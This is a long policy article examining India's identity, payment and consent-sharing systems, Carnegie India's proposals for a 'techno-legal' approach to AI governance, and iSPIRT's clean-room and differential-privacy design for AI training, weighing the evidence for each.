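# Carnegie India and the techno-legal approach to AI governance: can India's digital public infrastructure serve as a model?

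## How do India's digital identity, payment and consent systems enforce rules in software, and how well has it worked?

India runs national digital systems for identity, payments and the sharing of personal data. In each, software enforces some of the legal duties of the firms and agencies that use the system. Indian policy writers propose these systems as a model for governing artificial intelligence because a rule built into the software applies to every connected bank, app or agency at once, without an inspector having to visit each one.

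Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, built on open standards, that public bodies and private firms use to deliver services to a whole population. A techno-legal approach governs an activity by building legal duties into the technical systems it runs on, alongside or in place of written rules. Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023) tentatively gave that label to the way DPI handles regulation in *What is the DPI Approach?*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India. Under statute-first regulation, a legislature passes a law that sets duties and penalties, and firms work out how to comply. For example, a speed limit backed by fines is statute-first, while a device that stops a bus from exceeding the limit is techno-legal, though a law usually requires the owner to fit it.

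### Identity, payments and data

Indian technologists tend to describe the systems as layers. Sahamati's *FIU Adoption of Fair Use Framework for AA* (2025), a slide deck from an industry body, shows an identity layer built around Aadhaar, a payments layer built around the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), and a data layer that includes the account aggregators.

Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number tied to a name, address, photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. The Unique Identification Authority of India, a government body, has issued numbers to more than 1.3 billion people. When a ration shop or an office needs to know whether a visitor is who she claims to be, it sends her number and a fresh fingerprint scan to the central database, which compares the scan with the stored one and returns a yes or a no. The rule in code here is that stored fingerprints and iris scans stay inside.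 The Aadhaar Act forbids the authority to share them, and the interface has no reply that contains them, so an agency that wanted a copy could not get one by asking. (A separate service does return a person's name, address and photograph, with her consent.)

UPI lets a customer of one bank send money instantly to a customer of another, from any participating payment app. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a bank-owned company, operates it. Central bank rules generally require two independent proofs that the payer approved a payment. UPI usually gets them by tying the app to one phone and asking for a PIN. A component supplied by NPCI encrypts the PIN on the phone, so the payment app never receives it unencrypted. If either check fails, the payer's bank does not release the money. Small payments from a prepaid balance called UPI Lite need no PIN because the central bank granted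 an exemption.

The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) is a technical and legal design for sharing data by consent. Its first application was the account aggregator framework in finance, according to *DEPA Private Inferencing*, a post by iSPIRT, the volunteer technology group that helped design DEPA. An account aggregator is a company, licensed by the central bank, that delivers a customer's consent to her bank and then carries her data to the recipients she has approved. Under the coded rule, the bank releases nothing without a valid digital consent record. The current directions of the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (2025), also bar an aggregator from asking for or storing a customer's passwords and PINs, which prevents it from logging in to her account on her behalf.

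### A loan application, step by step

Suppose a borrower applies for a loan and the lender wants six months of her bank statements. She first registers with an aggregator and links her bank account to it. The lender then sends the aggregator a request stating what data it wants, for how long and why. According to Sahamati's *Consent Workflow*, the aggregator uses this request to create a consent record marked "pending" and shows it to the borrower. If she approves, the aggregator digitally signs the record and presents it to her bank. ReBIT's *Account Aggregator (AA) API*, the specification from the central bank's technology subsidiary, standardises these messages so that any bank can deal with any aggregator.

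Sahamati's *consent artefact one time consent for a loan application* gives a sample record for this situation. In plain words, it holds the following.

| Question | Field | Value in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Customer, data provider, data consumer | Identifiers for the borrower, her bank and the lender |
| What data? | Consent types and date range | Profile, summary and transactions, 1 June to 1 December 2019 |
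| For what purpose? | Purpose code and text | Code 103, processing a loan application |
| How often? | Fetch type | Once |
| How long may the lender keep it? | Data life | 15 days |
| When does the consent lapse? | Start and expiry | 6 December to 26 December 2019 |

The Reserve Bank of India requires every aggregator to let customers revoke consent for all or part of their data. The aggregator must then send the customer's bank a new consent record.

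Before releasing anything, the bank must verify that the consent is valid, that the request fits the dates and usage specified, and that the aggregator is genuine. It then signs the statements and sends them in real time. The aggregator checks the lender's identity and passes the statements on without keeping a copy.

Much of the borrower's protection is therefore automatic. The bank's software rejects a lender's request for statements from May 2019 because May lies outside the range. Requests also fail if they are made on 27 December or after the borrower withdraws consent, and a second download fails because the record permits only one. Changing "six months" to "six years" in the record invalidates the digital signature. The bank must also log every request, and a notice goes to an address in the record each time someone uses it, so the borrower's side can trace what happened if something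 looks wrong.

None of this extends to the lender's own computers. Once the statements arrive there, iSPIRT writes, neither the customer nor the bank can see whether the lender is only computing a credit score or also studying her spending to sell her other products, keeping the data too long, or merging it with data from elsewhere. It concludes that "today there are no technical means to ensure that consent is respected." iSPIRT is promoting a successor design that, like its DEPA for AI Training, keeps the data inside sealed computing environments. But it also co-designed the consent system, so it has little reason to exaggerate the system's weakness, and the record itself supports its claim.

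No technical barrier stops a lender from keeping the statements past the 15-day limit, but doing so breaks the central bank's directions, which forbid any use or disclosure that the consent record does not specify. For retention and purpose, the software only records the duty in a precise form, and a regulator still has to discover and punish any breach.

The bank's checks also cannot show whether the lender needed six months of statements, or whether a borrower short of money was free to refuse. To address the question of need, Sahamati, an industry body, has promoted fair-use standards drawn up in forums that include the participating firms. It credits the standards with a 22.5% fall in monthly data requests while the number of consents kept growing, but it is judging its own standards and has no comparison group. If the attribution is right, the improvement came from an agreement among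 firms, and the consent software had been letting the excess requests through.

### The laws underneath

Each of the systems rests on law, although the law did not always come first. The Aadhaar authority began work in 2009 under an executive order and issued its first numbers in 2010, but Parliament did not pass the Aadhaar Act until 2016. Until then, the world's largest biometric identity system had no statute of its own governing who could demand the number or what officials had to do for a person whose fingerprint check failed. UPI started in 2016 under an existing law, the Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007, which lets the central bank authorise payment systems, set their standards and penalise operators.

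The rules for account aggregators also came before the network. The central bank issued the first directions on 2 September 2016, according to the Department of Financial Services' *Account Aggregator Framework*, and the network went live five years later. The current directions, dated 28 November 2025, do several things that a consent record could not. They let the central bank cancel an aggregator's registration and require an outside audit of each aggregator's systems at least once every two years. They also require any firm under the central bank's supervision that joins to receive data to join as a provider too, if it holds data of the relevant kinds. Lenders might otherwise hold back, since a lender gains from seeing its rivals' data on a customer but may lose business by releasing its own.

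The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) applies across all sectors. Parliament enacted it on 11 August 2023, and the government issued the detailed Rules in November 2025 after a consultation that drew 6,915 submissions, according to the government's press office, PIB. The Act extends the aggregator idea beyond finance by creating the consent manager, a registered intermediary through which a person gives, reviews and withdraws consent to the use of her data. AZB & Partners' *Consent Managers under India’s DPDP Act and DPDP Rules* (2026) traces the concept directly to DEPA and the account aggregators.

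Like an aggregator, a consent manager is supposed to handle permissions without seeing the underlying data, which ELP's *Consent Manager under the DPDP Act* (2026) calls being "data blind". The Act also makes the consent manager answerable to the individual, whereas the consent pop-ups familiar in Europe act on behalf of the website that installs them, as Rijo points out in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (2026).

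Registration of consent managers has barely begun. Rule 4, which governs it, took effect on 13 November 2026, a year after the date of the Rules, according to DPDP Wiki's *Rule 4*. The next day, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) announced a portal where Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees can apply. No company could have completed registration by then, because the Data Protection Board must decide the applications and had no chairperson or members. MeitY had advertised for a chairperson and four members in May, but an official told Hindustan Times that the appointments were still not final on 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

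A registered manager would have little to do yet because, as Rijo notes, the provisions that let a person act through one start in May 2027. The main duties of firms that hold personal data, and the Board's inquiry and penalty process, start on 13 May 2027, according to the ministry statement in IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). Until then, a lender that misuses a borrower's statements could face action from the financial regulators but not from the Board.

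### How widely people use the systems

UPI has been widely adopted. In November 2026 it handled 24.72 billion payments, 21% more than a year earlier, worth 31.13 trillion rupees, according to NPCI data reported in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). That is about 824 million payments a day, averaging roughly 1,260 rupees each. In the first half of 2026 UPI carried 86.7% of all payment transactions in India by number but only 9.6% by value, which is consistent with people using it mainly for small purchases such as groceries and taxi fares.

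Every ordinary UPI payment runs through the same protocol, so the central bank and NPCI can change a rule for hundreds of millions of people without persuading each app to cooperate. The protocol has a limitation much like the one in the loan example. A correct PIN on the right phone shows that the account holder approved a payment, so the payment still passes the checks if a fraudster talked her into approving it.

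Account aggregators are smaller but now widely used. By September 2026 customers had granted 500 million consents that led to a data transfer and had linked more than 310 million accounts, according to Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026). Firms had downloaded data more than six billion times, or about twelve times per consent, so many consents must allow repeated access, unlike the single download in the sample record. In the financial year to March 2026, lenders used the system to make 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees, which was 11.8% of lending to individuals and small businesses by number and 8.4% by value. First-time borrowers took 18.2% of these loans.

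The Department of Financial Services counted seventeen licensed aggregators, with 989 institutions receiving data and 179 supplying it at the end of March 2026. The system has succeeded in moving data, but these figures are weaker evidence that it enforces rules. Sahamati's totals do not show how many of the borrowers would have got a loan with paper statements, and the volume of data shared would look the same if lenders routinely ignored the 15-day limit.

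### Aadhaar and exclusion

People who depend on subsidised food can go without it if a software check wrongly rejects them. The most careful evidence comes from *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), which reports a randomised experiment by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar in the eastern state of Jharkhand. The state was introducing machines in ration shops that matched a household member's fingerprint against Aadhaar before the shopkeeper handed over grain. The economists randomly assigned 87 of 132 sub-districts, with about 15 million beneficiaries in total, to receive the machines early and compared them with the 45 that received them later.

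On average, the machines did not change the value of the food households received or the amount that went missing along the way. They did raise households' cost of collecting rations by about 17%. But for the 23% of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card at the start, benefits fell by about 10%. The lack of any effect on theft makes sense because many shopkeepers stole by giving real customers less than their full ration. A fingerprint match confirms who came to the shop but doesn't check how much food they received.

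In 2017 the state went further and used the machines' transaction records to calculate how much grain each shopkeeper should still have, then cut new deliveries accordingly. Theft fell sharply, but so did rations, because shopkeepers who had already sold the missing stock passed part of the shortfall on to their customers. Between about a fifth and a third of the government's savings came from food that beneficiaries had previously received. This finding rests mainly on a comparison over time, so it is less secure than the randomised result, but it suggests that tighter control can both reduce corruption and hurt the intended recipients.

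The Supreme Court ruled on Aadhaar in September 2018, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. Four of the five judges upheld most of the Aadhaar Act and allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax. They struck down the provision that had let private companies demand it under contract, ended compulsory linking to bank accounts and mobile numbers, and cut how long the authority could keep authentication records from five years to six months. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, would have struck down the whole Act, in part because the government had passed it as a money bill, a procedure that denies the upper house a veto. The authentication system can check a fingerprint equally well for a ration shop or a phone company, so the court, and later Parliament, had to decide which of them could require the check. In 2019 Parliament allowed banks and phone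 companies to use Aadhaar again if the customer volunteers it.

The majority largely accepted the defenders' reply on exclusion. The government argued that Aadhaar brought benefits to far more people than it shut out, and assured the court that officials must accept other proof of identity when a fingerprint fails. On this view, an official who wrongly refuses someone has broken the rules, and the system should be repaired and kept. Survey evidence partly supports this reply. *State of Aadhaar* (2019), a survey of more than 160,000 people by the consultancy Dalberg, funded by Omidyar Network India, found that 0.8% had lost access to a major welfare service for a reason connected with Aadhaar, compared with 3.3% for other reasons. In a country of India's size, 0.8% is still millions of people, and they are likely to be among those least able to complain.

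An earlier experiment by the same three economists gives the defenders better support. In Andhra Pradesh they studied biometric smartcards for wage and pension payments, a state scheme separate from Aadhaar, and reported in 2016 that the cards reduced theft without reducing access to the programmes. Officials there could still pay a person by hand when the technology failed. The two schemes were also different in other ways, so the comparison cannot establish why their results differed. The comparison is still consistent with the defenders' claim that exclusion depends on what happens after a failed match. By that standard, though, a right to use other proof helps a hungry household only if the shopkeeper has a working way to accept it and a reason to do so.

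## What did Carnegie India's authors propose?

Carnegie India is the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. It takes no institutional positions on policy, so each proposal is its authors' own. Of the four most relevant texts, all from 2023 and 2024, the first argues that India should govern DPI by building legal duties into software, but it does not mention AI. The longest is about AI but bases its conclusions on a different argument. None of the four argues that India should govern AI by building legal duties into software.

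### Rules in code for digital public infrastructure

Keyzom Ngodup Massally, Rahul Matthan and Rudra Chaudhuri wrote their essay in May 2023, during India's G20 presidency, to give diplomats and negotiators a common vocabulary for DPI. Massally worked on digital policy at the United Nations Development Programme, Matthan was a partner at the law firm Trilegal, and Chaudhuri was the director of Carnegie India. The approach they called "techno-legal" has four elements.

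Privacy by design means a system protects personal data by default and at every stage. User autonomy means people decide when, how and with whom they share their data. Both ideas also appear outside India. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a law backed by heavy fines, requires data protection by design and gives people rights over their data.

Protocol-based supervision and obligations in code are central to the argument because they change what regulators and firms do. Under protocol-based supervision, a regulator controls the technical rules by which connected systems exchange messages, and it changes policy by changing those rules. Suppose the central bank wanted to limit borrowers' consent to one year. It could issue a direction, wait for hundreds of lenders to rewrite their forms, and send inspectors to check. Or it could change the shared specification so that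 every account aggregator's software rejects a consent record with a later expiry date. Massally and colleagues expect such changes to influence outcomes more directly than new regulations do.

Obligations in code apply to firms. When every step of a transaction is digital, software can carry out a duty that a firm might otherwise neglect, as the bank's software did in the loan example. Firms then comply "through the mere act of participation", and the authors conclude that governments can lighten the burden of proving compliance.

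That conclusion holds only for duties the shared system can carry out from start to finish. It does not apply, for example, to the 15-day limit on how long a lender may keep bank statements. The authors also give no figures for how much compliance work any existing system has saved.

The authors leave it unclear who would write the protocols. When discussing governance, they want regulators to take "direct control over the ecosystem", but when discussing markets, they want independent technical bodies to design the specifications so that powerful companies cannot capture them. These aims conflict, because a standards body independent enough to refuse a regulator's change would limit the regulator's control. Direct control may also reduce public scrutiny. Governments usually have to publish and defend a regulation, but the authors do not say what warning the public would get before a protocol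 changed, even though they acknowledge that DPI can exclude and surveil people.

### The "third way"

Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu, then researchers at Carnegie India, published *India's AI Strategy* in February 2024 (Mohanty and Sahu 2024). The paper drew on discussions at the annual technology summit that Carnegie India hosts with India's foreign ministry. They praised the country's use of DPI to bring people into the financial system. They treated this record as proof that India can deploy technology at scale, but did not suggest using DPI to enforce rules on AI.

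They wrote that India's domestic approach to regulating AI "remains lacking". Their main example was deepfakes, which persisted despite the government's ad hoc advisories and legal threats. They asked for technical guidance on applying India's 2021 principles for responsible AI, a taxonomy of risks, and an updated legal classification of the companies that build and supply AI. They also wanted liability rules, including "safe harbour" protections, which shield a firm from liability if it meets set conditions. These are ordinary tools of statute-first regulation. Even if software records which company supplied a model, a legislature or a court has to decide which company is liable for harm.

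Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, went furthest in presenting the techno-legal approach as an alternative to foreign regulation. He wrote in September that India had developed a "third way" of regulating the digital world, distinct from the American and European approaches, by "coding as opposed to regulating" privacy principles. Matthan had already used "third way" as the title of a book on data governance. Chaudhuri made the claim in two sentences of an essay about whether India should create an AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced AI, as Britain and the United States had done. He used it to show that India had taken its own approach before and could do so again.

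Taken literally, "coding as opposed to regulating" misdescribes the Indian systems, which all rest on law. The 2023 essay that Chaudhuri co-wrote was more careful and recommended combining code with the right mix of policies, regulations and institutions.

Chaudhuri had found opinion divided on the institute. Supporters wanted testing skills that the government lacked and a stronger voice for developing countries in setting global norms. Sceptics in industry and government expected another regulatory bureaucracy. He proposed keeping the institute out of domestic regulation, which ministries and existing committees could handle. It might be based at a leading technical university, where researchers from Kenya or Germany could work on farming, water or health with cheap computing power and open-source models.

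This would answer the sceptics, but it would also distance the people who study how AI systems fail from the officials who write the rules. A techno-legal scheme for AI would need the two groups to work closely together.

### Light-touch rules for AI

Mohanty and Sahu (2024) returned to the subject in November with a full-length paper, *India's Advance on AI Regulation*. They interviewed 17 senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, all anonymously, and drew on several months of public and closed-door discussions. They found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for now and that existing laws could deal with many of the risks. No industry representative they spoke to supported a standalone law, though some lawyers did. Mohanty and Sahu do not say how many of the 17 held each view, so the interviews are better evidence of which positions exist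 than of how common they are.

The argument about cost is fairly thin. Nobody had estimated what an AI law would cost Indian businesses, so Mohanty and Sahu cite the European Commission's estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion. They concede that this is a small fraction of the European economy, and by their own figures even the upper estimate is about 0.02% of a year's output. They also report that executives fear giving officials wide discretion to impose fines, and they warn of lawsuits over unclear rules. But they acknowledge that delay does harm that is hard to measure, and that the Information Technology Act of 2000, an early statute, may have helped Indian e-commerce grow.

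They are more persuasive on state capacity. Interviewees told them that the government lacks technical expertise and investigative powers, often fails to issue clear and timely guidance, and enforces rules inconsistently. In March 2024 the government ordered companies, with immediate effect, to get its permission before deploying certain AI models, but withdrew the order after sharp criticism. One official blamed the order on another agency's influence, which suggests that MeitY did not fully control policy in its own field.

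To address this weakness, Mohanty and Sahu recommend an AI safety institute to supply expertise, and either more resources for MeitY or a new regulator. A supporter of the techno-legal approach could instead argue that a state with few inspectors should let software do the checking. The main text of Mohanty and Sahu's paper never mentions the techno-legal approach or DPI. Their case for light-touch rules rests on cost, state capacity and the economic promise of AI, and they could have made it about a country without Aadhaar or UPI. Sahu (2025) presented the paper in the same terms two months later in *India's AI Regulation Journey*.

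They proposed self-regulation for at least the next six to twelve months. Companies would make voluntary commitments on safety testing, misinformation, privacy and security, and industry bodies would write codes for particular sectors. Meanwhile, regulators could learn from the companies and avoid the expense of running a new regime. One executive said companies would have some reason to comply because it could help them win procurement contracts.

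Some interviewees were unconvinced by self-regulation. One said that it "doesn't do much to separate good actors from bad actors", and executives pointed to a recent failed industry attempt at generative AI guidelines. In a separate paper for the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Mohanty similarly describes general support for self-regulation but disagreement over whether high-risk uses need binding rules.

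Many of the experts supported co-regulation, in which the government develops or endorses standards for industry to follow. They told Mohanty and Sahu that India needed it urgently and that it might suit high-risk uses best. But Mohanty and Sahu advise against it for AI until it has worked in another field. They cite the government's unwillingness to cede authority, and conflicts of interest and weak finances in the bodies concerned. They note that the government rejected several industry proposals for co-regulation in online gaming and left the field without working rules.

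The account aggregator network, which the authors do not consider in their main text, might have served as a counterexample. It was a working Indian case of government and industry sharing the work, although the central bank's powers over it bring it closer to full regulation than anything the gaming companies had proposed.

Mohanty and Sahu did not want to rely on goodwill indefinitely, so they asked for reserve legal powers that would let the government specify which companies in the AI supply chain a rule applies to. If evidence of market failure emerged, the government could also create new rights for citizens or impose duties on any class of company, such as testing, audits and human oversight. They thought some new rights already deserved consideration, including compensation for the misuse of AI and a right to object to automated decisions.

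Their position is therefore less hostile to legislation than "light-touch" suggests. They oppose a comprehensive AI law for now, but the powers they want could later produce much of what such a law would contain. Powers this broad are also hard to reconcile with the executives' fear of official discretion. The main check on these powers is the requirement for evidence, and the government that held them would presumably judge the evidence too.

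### Who makes the techno-legal case for AI?

Matthan, a co-author of the 2023 essay, has warned against extending the idea too far. In January 2025, MeitY published a draft report on AI governance that relied heavily on techno-legal measures. It suggested giving everyone in the AI supply chain a permanent digital identity and using DEPA's consent record to log their activities, so that investigators could identify who was to blame for a harm.

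Matthan rejects the suggestion in *The Report on AI Regulation* (2025), a newspaper column, although he describes himself as perhaps the strongest supporter of embedding regulation in technology. He objects that consent managers cannot establish such identities or see the data that passes through them. If an AI tool misread a patient's scan, the consent record could show that the hospital had permission to share the scan, but not why the tool got it wrong. He also dislikes turning a system built for privacy into one for tracking people and companies. Like Mohanty and Sahu, he thinks India needs no AI-specific law.

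Posts on his blog, *Ex Machina*, suggest where he sees the difficulty. In November 2024 he credited account aggregators with putting most data protection principles into code, except limits on how a recipient uses the data. Ten days later he wrote that AI is probabilistic while the legal system gives binary answers, and called for a new approach to liability. Coded rules have the same difficulty with AI, since they work best on questions with a definite answer, such as whether a consent has expired.

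Four iSPIRT volunteers replied to the column in iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*. They argue that techno-legal regulation is the only practicable and scalable way to regulate AI effectively, because India lacks the judges and auditors to police AI by other means. For liability, they point to a proposed separate system that would log who did what without storing the content. This partly concedes Matthan's point, since it no longer relies on the consent record to establish liability. A white paper from the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, summarised by the data protection industry body DSCI (2026), also argues for embedding legal obligations in the architecture of AI systems.

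Carnegie India's current researchers do not take up that argument in their main recent publication on AI, *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), which assesses the AI summit India hosted in February 2026. Nidhi Singh uses "third way" there to mean a diplomatic course between the competing visions of the major AI powers, and does not refer to rules in code. Konark Bhandari mentions the DPI tradition once, in describing a government plan to widen access to computing power, data and models. Adarsh Ranjan criticises voluntary guidelines when discussing the water and electricity that data centres consume, and calls the lack of binding requirements a significant gap.

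### The authors' roles in government work

Matthan and Mohanty sat on the committee that drafted the government's AI guidelines, according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The announcement lists Mohanty as a fellow of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and Matthan as a partner at Trilegal. Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of iSPIRT, was also a member. Massally, Chaudhuri and Sahu are not listed.

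Matthan's official work began much earlier. He has served on government committees on non-personal data and household finance, according to *The Third Way*, an interview with him published by Law and Other Things. His Carnegie India biography describes him as the finance ministry's adviser on DPI. Carnegie India itself was a "knowledge partner" to one of the working groups at the 2026 summit, as Singh and colleagues disclose.

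The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) describe India's approach as a techno-legal framework supported by voluntary measures and DPI. This wording combines the main idea of the 2023 essay with the main recommendation of the November 2024 paper, but it is weak evidence that either text shaped the policy. MeitY appointed the drafting committee in July 2025, according to PIB. The ministry's own draft had already relied on techno-legal measures six months earlier, and Sharma's organisation had been promoting them as well. Because the membership overlapped, the government's adoption of these ideas is also not an independent endorsement of them.

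## How would safeguards be built into AI systems?

The most developed Indian design is DEPA for AI Training, which would let a developer train a model on sensitive records without getting a readable copy of them. The records would come from hospitals, banks and public agencies, according to *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026). MeitY launched a handbook on the design in Bengaluru on 31 October 2026 with iSPIRT's support, according to *MeitY launches handbook for controlled AI training* (Makhana Mornings, 2026).

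The consent record used by account aggregators works well when one borrower shares one set of statements for one decision. A diagnostic model may learn from a million scans, and a hospital can't easily ask a million patients for consent. Withdrawing consent also has less effect once the model is trained. A bank can stop sending a borrower's statements, but each patient's scans have already influenced all of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. The only reliable way to remove one patient's influence is to retrain the model without that patient's scans.

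### Training inside a clean room

Suppose three hospitals want a company to train a model that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays. iSPIRT describes a similar project among drug companies, and the steps would be much the same.

The hospitals and the company first sign an electronic contract that software can read and carry out. It states which scans the company may use, for what purpose and with what privacy protection, and how the parties will share any income. A firm called a data collaborative might organise the project, prepare the scans and collect the payments.

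Each hospital then encrypts its scans and uploads them to a "confidential clean room". The clean room relies on a trusted execution environment, a feature of modern processors that isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine. A customer can therefore use a cloud computer without trusting the cloud company's software, including the operating system (*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, 2024).

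Before the clean room decrypts anything, the processor produces a signed statement of which program it is running. If that program and the contract terms pass the checks, the clean room decrypts the scans, combines them and trains the model. It outputs only the model and the logs. Only the company can decrypt the model, so the hospitals cannot copy it. The logs let an auditor see which datasets went in, who signed the contract and how much privacy protection the training used up.

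iSPIRT sometimes says that under this design data never changes hands. That is a little misleading, since encrypted copies do travel to the clean room. The real protection is that neither the company nor the cloud provider can read them there, provided that the processor has no flaw an attacker can exploit.

### Differential privacy and the privacy budget

A model can reveal information about its training data even if the scans themselves are kept secret. According to NWQuantum's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data*, an attacker who questions a medical model carefully may be able to work out whether a particular patient's records were in the training data. If every patient in the data had tuberculosis, the attacker would then know that this patient had it too.

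Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on this leak. Let M be a training procedure that includes some deliberate randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's records. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Any result must be almost as likely without that person's records as with them. The number ε (epsilon) sets how close the two probabilities must be. They can differ by a factor of up to about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, and up to about 2.7 when ε is 1. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare results that break this limit.

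The software limits how far any one record can shift the model at each training step, then adds random noise. A smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

The privacy budget is the total ε that the data holders allow. Every training run on the same records uses part of it, and the simplest accounting method adds up the ε values of the runs. When the budget runs out, the system blocks further runs.

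Here is how that might work for the three hospitals, with invented numbers. They set a total budget of 4, and each run uses 1. An attacker who sees every model starts out 50% sure that a certain patient's scan is in the data. The last column shows the highest confidence he could reach under the guarantee, taking δ as zero.

| Run | Total spent | Budget left | Attacker's highest possible confidence |
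|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| 5 | Would be 5 | None | The system refuses the run |

The 98% is a worst case, and real attacks usually do much less well. But it shows that staying within a budget may protect a patient very little. The software would enforce a budget of 40 as strictly as a budget of 4, so the protection depends on whoever picks the number. Hospitals and companies that want an accurate model have a reason to pick a high one.

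The refusal can also make mistakes harder to fix. Suppose the hospitals discover after the fourth run that the model misses tuberculosis in children, because few of the scans came from children. The privacy accounting would not have revealed this, since a biased or wrong model can still satisfy the formula. To retrain on the same scans, the hospitals would have to raise the budget, which weakens their promise to patients. Planning eight runs at 0.5 each would have left more chances to correct the model, but each run would have needed more noise.

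Differential privacy does not stop a model from learning facts about groups either. If the model links one district with a high risk of disease, an insurer could use it to charge everyone there more, including people whose scans were never in the data. The contract might forbid the company to sell the model to insurers, but once the model has left the clean room, the hospitals would have to discover a sale and go to court to enforce the ban. Technical control ends when the model reaches the company, just as it ended in the loan example when the statements reached the lender.

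iSPIRT's proposed log of who did what, the AI Chain, would help to show where a faulty model came from. iSPIRT is clear about what the log is not for. It cannot establish that an output is true, judge whether a model is fair or safe, or control companies that stay outside the system.

### Can a privacy budget replace consent?

Critics have already objected that the handbook's design moves away from individual consent and mostly benefits institutions. iSPIRT volunteers reply to them in *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy* and the posts published with it.

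iSPIRT's best evidence that consent requirements can skew medical data is a Canadian stroke registry that had to ask each patient for consent. Among patients who agreed, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those whose consent the registry did not have. A model trained only on the first group would have learned from patients who were less likely to die than stroke patients overall. iSPIRT fears that India's rural poor would similarly be underrepresented if clinic patients had to approve each use of their records.

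The example shows that relying on consent can distort medical data, but not that a privacy budget protects everything that consent protects. A patient may not want her scan to help build a product for insurers, even if nobody could ever trace the scan to her.

iSPIRT's own statements on the law point in different directions. An earlier post said that clean rooms remove the need for consent to data sharing, while the reply to critics says that consent should remain wherever the law requires it. The DPDP Act governs the use of personal data in training, and the committee that wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* listed the scope of the Act's exemptions for AI among the questions still to settle. A hospital could therefore follow the technical design exactly and still be unsure whether it was acting lawfully.

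iSPIRT says data collaboratives could bargain on behalf of patients as a group and pass part of the income on to them. The design allows these payments but does not require them.

### What is in use and what is only on paper

iSPIRT has released open-source software for DEPA for AI Training. iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training*, a post about the release, presents scenarios that developers can try, including brain tumour scans and the risk of loan default. At the time of that post the software could not yet fine-tune large language models, the kind behind chatbots. These are demonstrations, and iSPIRT's posts do not describe hospitals or banks using the system to train a model for actual use.

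The handbook does not change that by itself, since iSPIRT calls it a draft for discussion. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) reports a claim that the draft could generate $500 billion in value by 2030. There is no working deployment to measure, so that figure is at best a guess about demand.

A related design, DEPA Private Inferencing, is in use. Inference means running a finished model or program on new data to get an answer. iSPIRT reports that the first deployment, between a large commercial bank and a financial technology company, processed more than two million private inferences within two weeks, 99% of them in less than a tenth of a second.

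The company wanted to know whether its customers already had accounts at the bank. It sent their encrypted details to a clean room that held the bank's customer list, and got back a yes or a no. The bank could not see or keep the details. The clean room had to prove it was running approved code before it could decrypt the details. Samyog, a non-profit that iSPIRT describes as neutral, approves the code and runs the service that releases the keys.

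If iSPIRT's figures are right, clean rooms can handle ordinary banking traffic quickly. The figures are weaker evidence about AI, because checking a name against a list is far simpler than diagnosing a disease. The result of a name check is either right or wrong, and a bank can easily verify it. The test also did not involve a privacy budget or several institutions training a model together.

Much of the organisation around the technology is still only planned. iSPIRT expects most data collaboratives to be businesses that earn money when companies use data, but it also wants them to make sure everyone follows the rules. A self-regulatory organisation would set standards and supervise the collaboratives. Its independence would matter a great deal, because a collaborative would lose the fee if it turned down a doubtful project.

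Critics also point out that Finland and Britain already run secure environments for health data. iSPIRT accepts that its components are not new, but says its standard contracts would let strangers work together at scale. It cites a brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine, an American hospital group, in which 71 institutions trained a model together but, by iSPIRT's account, spent years negotiating the legal agreements. That is a plausible reason to standardise contracts, but it also means that the technology had already worked elsewhere. DEPA's main addition is therefore the contracts, which have the least evidence behind them so far.

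### The India AI Governance Guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY published in November 2025, describe a techno-legal approach as one in which "digital architecture enforces what law requires". They recommend the approach where a clear regulatory aim already exists and many people would benefit, and say it tends to work best with measures that have already been tested. They suggest using it to show where a piece of content came from, protect privacy during AI development, and make automated decisions about people's lives or livelihoods more transparent.

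The committee says these tools should "buttress existing policy choices", and that regulators should encourage them where a policy on privacy, security or fairness is already in place.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* discuss digital public infrastructure (DPI) mainly as a way to spread AI. Developers could use India's identity, payment and data-sharing systems to offer low-cost services to large numbers of people, and the Guidelines add that this could build privacy and security into those services by design. That holds only for the functions DPI handles. An AI farming adviser that logs users in through Aadhaar can reliably identify them, but its advice on pesticides may still be wrong.

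The committee is similarly cautious about DEPA for AI Training, its main example. It says the design makes the use of personal data more transparent and easier to audit, but may reduce a model's performance and has only a limited role after training. It therefore also wants audits for bias, explanations of how systems reach decisions, and specific rules for sensitive sectors.

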